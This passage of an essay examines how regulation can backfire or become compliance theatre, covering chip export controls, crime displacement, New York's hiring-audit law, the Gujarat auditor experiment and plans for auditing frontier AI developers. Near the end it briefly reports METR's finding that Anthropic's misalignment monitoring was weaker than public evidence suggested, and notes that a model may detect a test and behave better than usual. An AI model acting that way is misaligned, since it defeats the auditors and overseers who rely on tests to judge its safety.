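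The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would invest in it without a rule, and even a weak standard could only help. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and that every company that stays in the market obeys the standard. In a more complicated version, where companies choose both safety and performance, simulations again showed some standards backfiring and others helping both companies.

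The model is most relevant to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI and not the makers of general-purpose AI. The EU AI Act covers both these makers and the companies that adapt their products, and the main obligations in California's and New York's laws fall on the developers of the largest AI models. Under the model, a weak EU standard for companies that adapt AI could be harmful if the standard for makers had little effect, but the model does not predict that these laws will make AI less safe.

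### Switching to different chips

Since 2022 the US has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, although the details have changed several times. The restrictions are meant to slow China's development of advanced AI, particularly for military use. Chinese companies can respond by designing and making their own chips, which is displacement to another method.

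Chinese chips have not fully replaced American ones. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In November, Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. This is good evidence that a shortage of chips still limits Chinese developers, though comparing two sites does not measure the gap between the countries.

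But the substitution is already happening. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already answered a substantial number of live user requests for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode (2026) reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Training a leading model is a different and usually harder job for a chip, so the announcement does not show that Huawei's chips can replace Nvidia's for training.

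China wanted its own chip industry before the restrictions began, so the restrictions can't account for all of Huawei's progress. But they gave Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips. The more these developers rely on Huawei, the less influence the US has over them, because it can't threaten to cut off chips they no longer need. The restrictions may therefore slow Chinese AI for some years but make it harder to regulate from outside later.

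### Does displacement cancel the benefit?

Research on crime does not support the assumption, often made by people who warn about displacement, that whatever a rule stops in one place will reappear in full elsewhere. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier to commit, such as better locks and lighting. They found displacement in 26% of their observations, and in 27% they found a spillover benefit, meaning that crime also fell where the measure did not apply. In the 13 studies that allowed an overall comparison, the amount of crime that moved to other places tended to be smaller than the reduction the measure achieved.

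The 26% figure is not an estimate of how often AI rules will displace development. Many offenders act on an opportunity close to home and do not look for another when it disappears, but an AI company can pay lawyers to compare countries, plan a move years ahead, and rent computers abroad while its staff stay where they are. Advanced AI development is also concentrated in a few companies, so a single departure could move a large share of the risk. Crime researchers usually look for displacement in neighbouring areas, but an AI company may move to another continent.

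Staff, electricity supplies and customers also tie companies to places, and a company that moves abroad must still follow the sales rules of any market it sells in. Rules in one place can benefit customers elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for companies' tendency to apply EU standards worldwide when maintaining two versions of a product would cost more. A company that tests a model thoroughly for Europe has little reason to give other customers an untested one, although Apple's delays show that some companies do keep European products separate.

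The net-harm test shows how much risky development can move elsewhere before a rule stops reducing total harm. In a hypothetical case, ten companies in one country develop biology models, and each creates 10 units of expected harm a year by making it easier to produce a pathogen. The country requires safety measures that cut each company's expected harm to 2 units. Seven companies comply, and three move abroad and continue as before.

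Harm within the country falls from 100 units to 14, so the rule prevents 86. The three companies that left still create 30 units of harm abroad, and suppose that delays to useful research cause another 6. The net benefit is 86 − (30 + 6), or 50 units, so the rule is still well worth having, even though displacement has removed a good deal of its value.

If the new host country has weaker security and each company that moves becomes twice as dangerous, the harm moved rises to 60 units and the net benefit falls to 20. The rule still prevents more harm than it causes, but it has lost more than three-quarters of its benefit. The same three companies move in both versions, but the rule is now counterproductive by Grabosky's definition, which includes rules whose harm cancels most of the good they do. With these numbers, the companies would have to become more than two and a half times as dangerous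 before the world would be better off without the rule. A government that counted only the harm inside its borders would miss the harm that moved abroad, though a pathogen released there could still harm its own citizens.

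## Can outside auditors make AI rules work, or do they produce paperwork?

An AI company can satisfy many rules by hiring an auditor and publishing a report, whether or not its software becomes any safer. Compliance that does not reduce the harm a rule addresses is compliance theatre. But regulators often lack the staff and expertise to check companies themselves, so they may have to ask outsiders for help.

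### Why regulators ask for help

In "Using Nongovernmental Resources to Foster Regulatory Compliance", published in the journal *Governance* in 1995, Grabosky examined how governments can enlist businesses and voluntary groups to help secure compliance. These third parties include auditors, insurers, customers and campaign groups. A third party that does part of a regulator's work is called a surrogate regulator.

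Governments can require outsiders to help enforce rules, pay them to do it, or leave it to volunteers. For example, the law requires banks to report suspicious payments, a reward may attract informers, and an environmental group may test a river on its own initiative. Outsiders often know things the regulator doesn't, and a firm that ignores an inspector's letter may still listen to its insurer. But outsiders have their own interests, so Grabosky's article covers safeguards as well as benefits.

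He developed the idea with Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair in the book *Smart Regulation* (1998). In a later summary, also titled *Smart regulation*, Gunningham and Sinclair (2017) describe it as adding two sides to responsive regulation's pyramid of persuasion and penalties, one for industry bodies and one for third parties. These groups can also put increasing pressure on a firm and refer a stubborn case to the government.

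Gunningham and Sinclair's best example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after a near meltdown. The institute relied on education, peer pressure and nagging, and most plants responded. After five frustrating years with those that didn't, the institute turned to the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. Gunningham and Sinclair call the commission the "gorilla in the closet" because the industry's scheme depended on it. They also warn against escalating gradually when there is a serious risk of imminent catastrophe, which would rule out that approach for an AI model that could soon help someone release a pathogen.

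In *Beyond Responsive Regulation* (2013), Grabosky worried more about what happens when the state is weak. Private regulators may fail or be accountable to nobody, and state regulators may wither, or never develop, because private ones seem to be doing the job. His chapter in *Regulatory Theory* (2017) gives an example of volunteers at their best. *The Guardian* put hundreds of thousands of documents about British politicians' expenses online, and more than 25,000 people checked them for questionable claims. But volunteers can also be mistaken or malicious, as when people persistently alleged that Procter & Gamble's logo was a satanic symbol.

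In his 1996 chapter, Grabosky warns that paying informers can also lead to bribery, fabricated offences and blackmail. Someone who knows about an offence can demand money from the offender to keep quiet, and can later demand more. A government that offered rewards for reporting safety violations at AI companies would need to check the evidence independently before paying.

### Compliance as a ritual

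People can produce the appearance of compliance without meaning to deceive anyone. John Braithwaite calls this regulatory ritualism, an idea he adapted from Robert Merton's description of people who keep following the approved procedure after losing sight of its purpose. He applied it to nursing homes in *Regulating Aged Care* (2007), written with Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite. When inspectors criticise a home for poor care, it can respond by writing better care plans, which don't help residents if staff never use them. Inspectors may accept this because a missing document is easier to prove than neglect.

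Paperwork can help when people act on it, as they did with the accident reports that made flying safer. A useful test of an audit is therefore whether a bad result would lead anyone to do something differently.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial AI systems. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent audit from the past year before using certain software to decide whom to hire or promote. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law.

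The main number in an audit is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group*

If the software selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but doesn't set a minimum. Its supporters expected job seekers to avoid employers with bad results, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer software.

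*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check on whether job seekers could find the results. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit report. The employers were mainly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the study is weak evidence about less professional jobs.

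The evidence does not show that about 95% of the employers broke the law. The law covers software only if an employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human staff. Two employers can use identical software and have different obligations, depending on how much weight their managers give its scores. Each employer decides for itself whether its software is covered, and outsiders can't see how it decided.

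An employer with no published audit may therefore have no such software, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may also have hidden a bad result or put the report where nobody could find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" when the public cannot tell whether an employer has complied. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

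Employers can also change their procedures to stay outside the law. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains in *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law* that an employer is not covered if human managers play the predominant role in its decisions. This could be an improvement if managers start to think for themselves, but if they approve whatever the software recommends and describe the decision as their own, it is creative adaptation. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs but still used it elsewhere.

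The audits that employers did publish looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring systems on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

The law gives such clients a perverse incentive, because withholding a bad ratio may be cheaper than publishing it. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, but publishing a bad ratio could help someone bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The published ratios are consistent with employers withholding bad results, but do not prove that they do.

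### What the city's enforcers missed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% of which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

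The 32 companies had all published audits, so this comparison shows how badly DCWP checked the employers that came forward, but not how many others were breaking the law. DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it waits for complaints and doesn't receive most of them, so it would be unlikely to see such evidence even if it existed.

DCWP fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations and promised better training and stricter reviews of audits. It refused to look into why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. These refusals matter more than the promises, because job seekers rarely know that software rejected them and so have little reason to complain.

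Enforcement may have become stricter since then. Sam Levine became commissioner at the start of 2026, and the mayor has given the agency more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. Nobody has repeated the Comptroller's comparison to see whether the agency now catches more.

Even well-enforced audits would miss some disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examines the whole hiring process at Barcelona's public employment agency. Women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired, so an audit of the kind New York requires would find no significant disparity. But the researchers found five disparities at earlier stages, with causes that included the mix of vacancies, the keywords staff chose and the way employers picked from shortlists. Some of these are human decisions that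 a software audit would not cover. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study that similarly found hiring software can pass a bias audit and still discriminate by race and role.

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has increased or reduced discrimination, so this evidence doesn't show that the law is counterproductive in Grabosky's sense. It could do harm if a clean audit led employers to trust unfair software, but no one has measured whether this happens. The evidence for compliance theatre is stronger, particularly for employers that commissioned an audit and hid the result.

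### Changing who pays the auditor

New York's employers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies do in most industries. This gives an auditor a reason to be lenient. Let *B* be the business an auditor expects to gain by pleasing a client, *q* the chance that someone discovers a false report, and *L* what the auditor would then lose. An auditor who cares only about money will shade the report if:

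*B > q × L*

Suppose an auditor gains $50,000 of future work by being lenient and loses $200,000 if caught cheating. The expected loss is $10,000 if the chance of being caught is 5%, and $40,000 if it is 20%, so cheating pays in both cases. But if the client can no longer choose its auditor, the auditor may gain almost nothing from leniency. Even a modest chance of being caught is then enough to deter cheating, unless the client offers a bribe.

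In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested such a change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules already barred auditors from working for the same client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off those who cheated. Even so, auditors often charged less than it would have cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that some never took them.

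The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, compared with the 24,000 or so that other factories reported paying.
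- A second team made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the second team's earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report this falsely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from hiring more honest auditors.

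The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

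The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution. The regulator usually saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a factory's electricity, for extreme violations, so these factories had the most to fear from an honest report. Without those penalties, honest audits might not have reduced pollution.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the factories received all four parts at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests they helped. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

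New York's hiring audits are a promising place to try the same thing. There are many employers, and the auditors all calculate the same ratios, so the city could assign auditors and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the calculations. The city would first have to settle which employers the law covers, because an employer that declares itself exempt isn't audited.

### Auditing the largest AI developers

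Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Unlike in New York, a missing audit should be easy to notice, because outsiders can find out whether a company is a large AI developer much more easily than they can find out how much weight a manager gives to a score.

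Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised outside audits sooner. Under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, they are to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The first auditors may therefore start work before anyone has settled what they should check against. The companies will also hire their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

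An outside reviewer can still be critical. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

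METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting a critic see the material, but a reviewer that relies on a company's permission has to consider whether it will be invited back, a worry that a legal right of access would remove.

Central payment would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to apply to AI. Developers could pay into a fund, and a public body could use it to pay auditors a fixed fee. Random assignment would be harder, because few groups have the skills to audit an advanced model and each needs time to learn how a company works. But even with only four or five qualified groups, random assignment would stop a developer from picking the most lenient one.

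Repeating the auditors' work would be harder still. In Gujarat, the second team measured the same pollutants at the same chimney or outlet. A second AI auditor could rerun a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, but couldn't check by measurement a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low. A model may also detect a test and behave better than it does in ordinary use, much as Volkswagen's cars did in the laboratory.

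Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private bodies a larger role. In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), they propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition would reward regulators for finding cheaper and better methods, and a private firm can usually pay technical experts more than a government can.

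Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, as Gujarat's factories apparently did with their auditors. To prevent this, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government supervise the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fail to deliver the required outcomes. This could work for harms frequent enough to measure, such as errors in medical software. But a regulator that is careless about rare disasters could have a perfect record for years, so the government would have to inspect its methods as well as its results. That would require officials who can test advanced models themselves, and Grabosky feared that states that rely on private regulators would lose such expertise or never acquire it.
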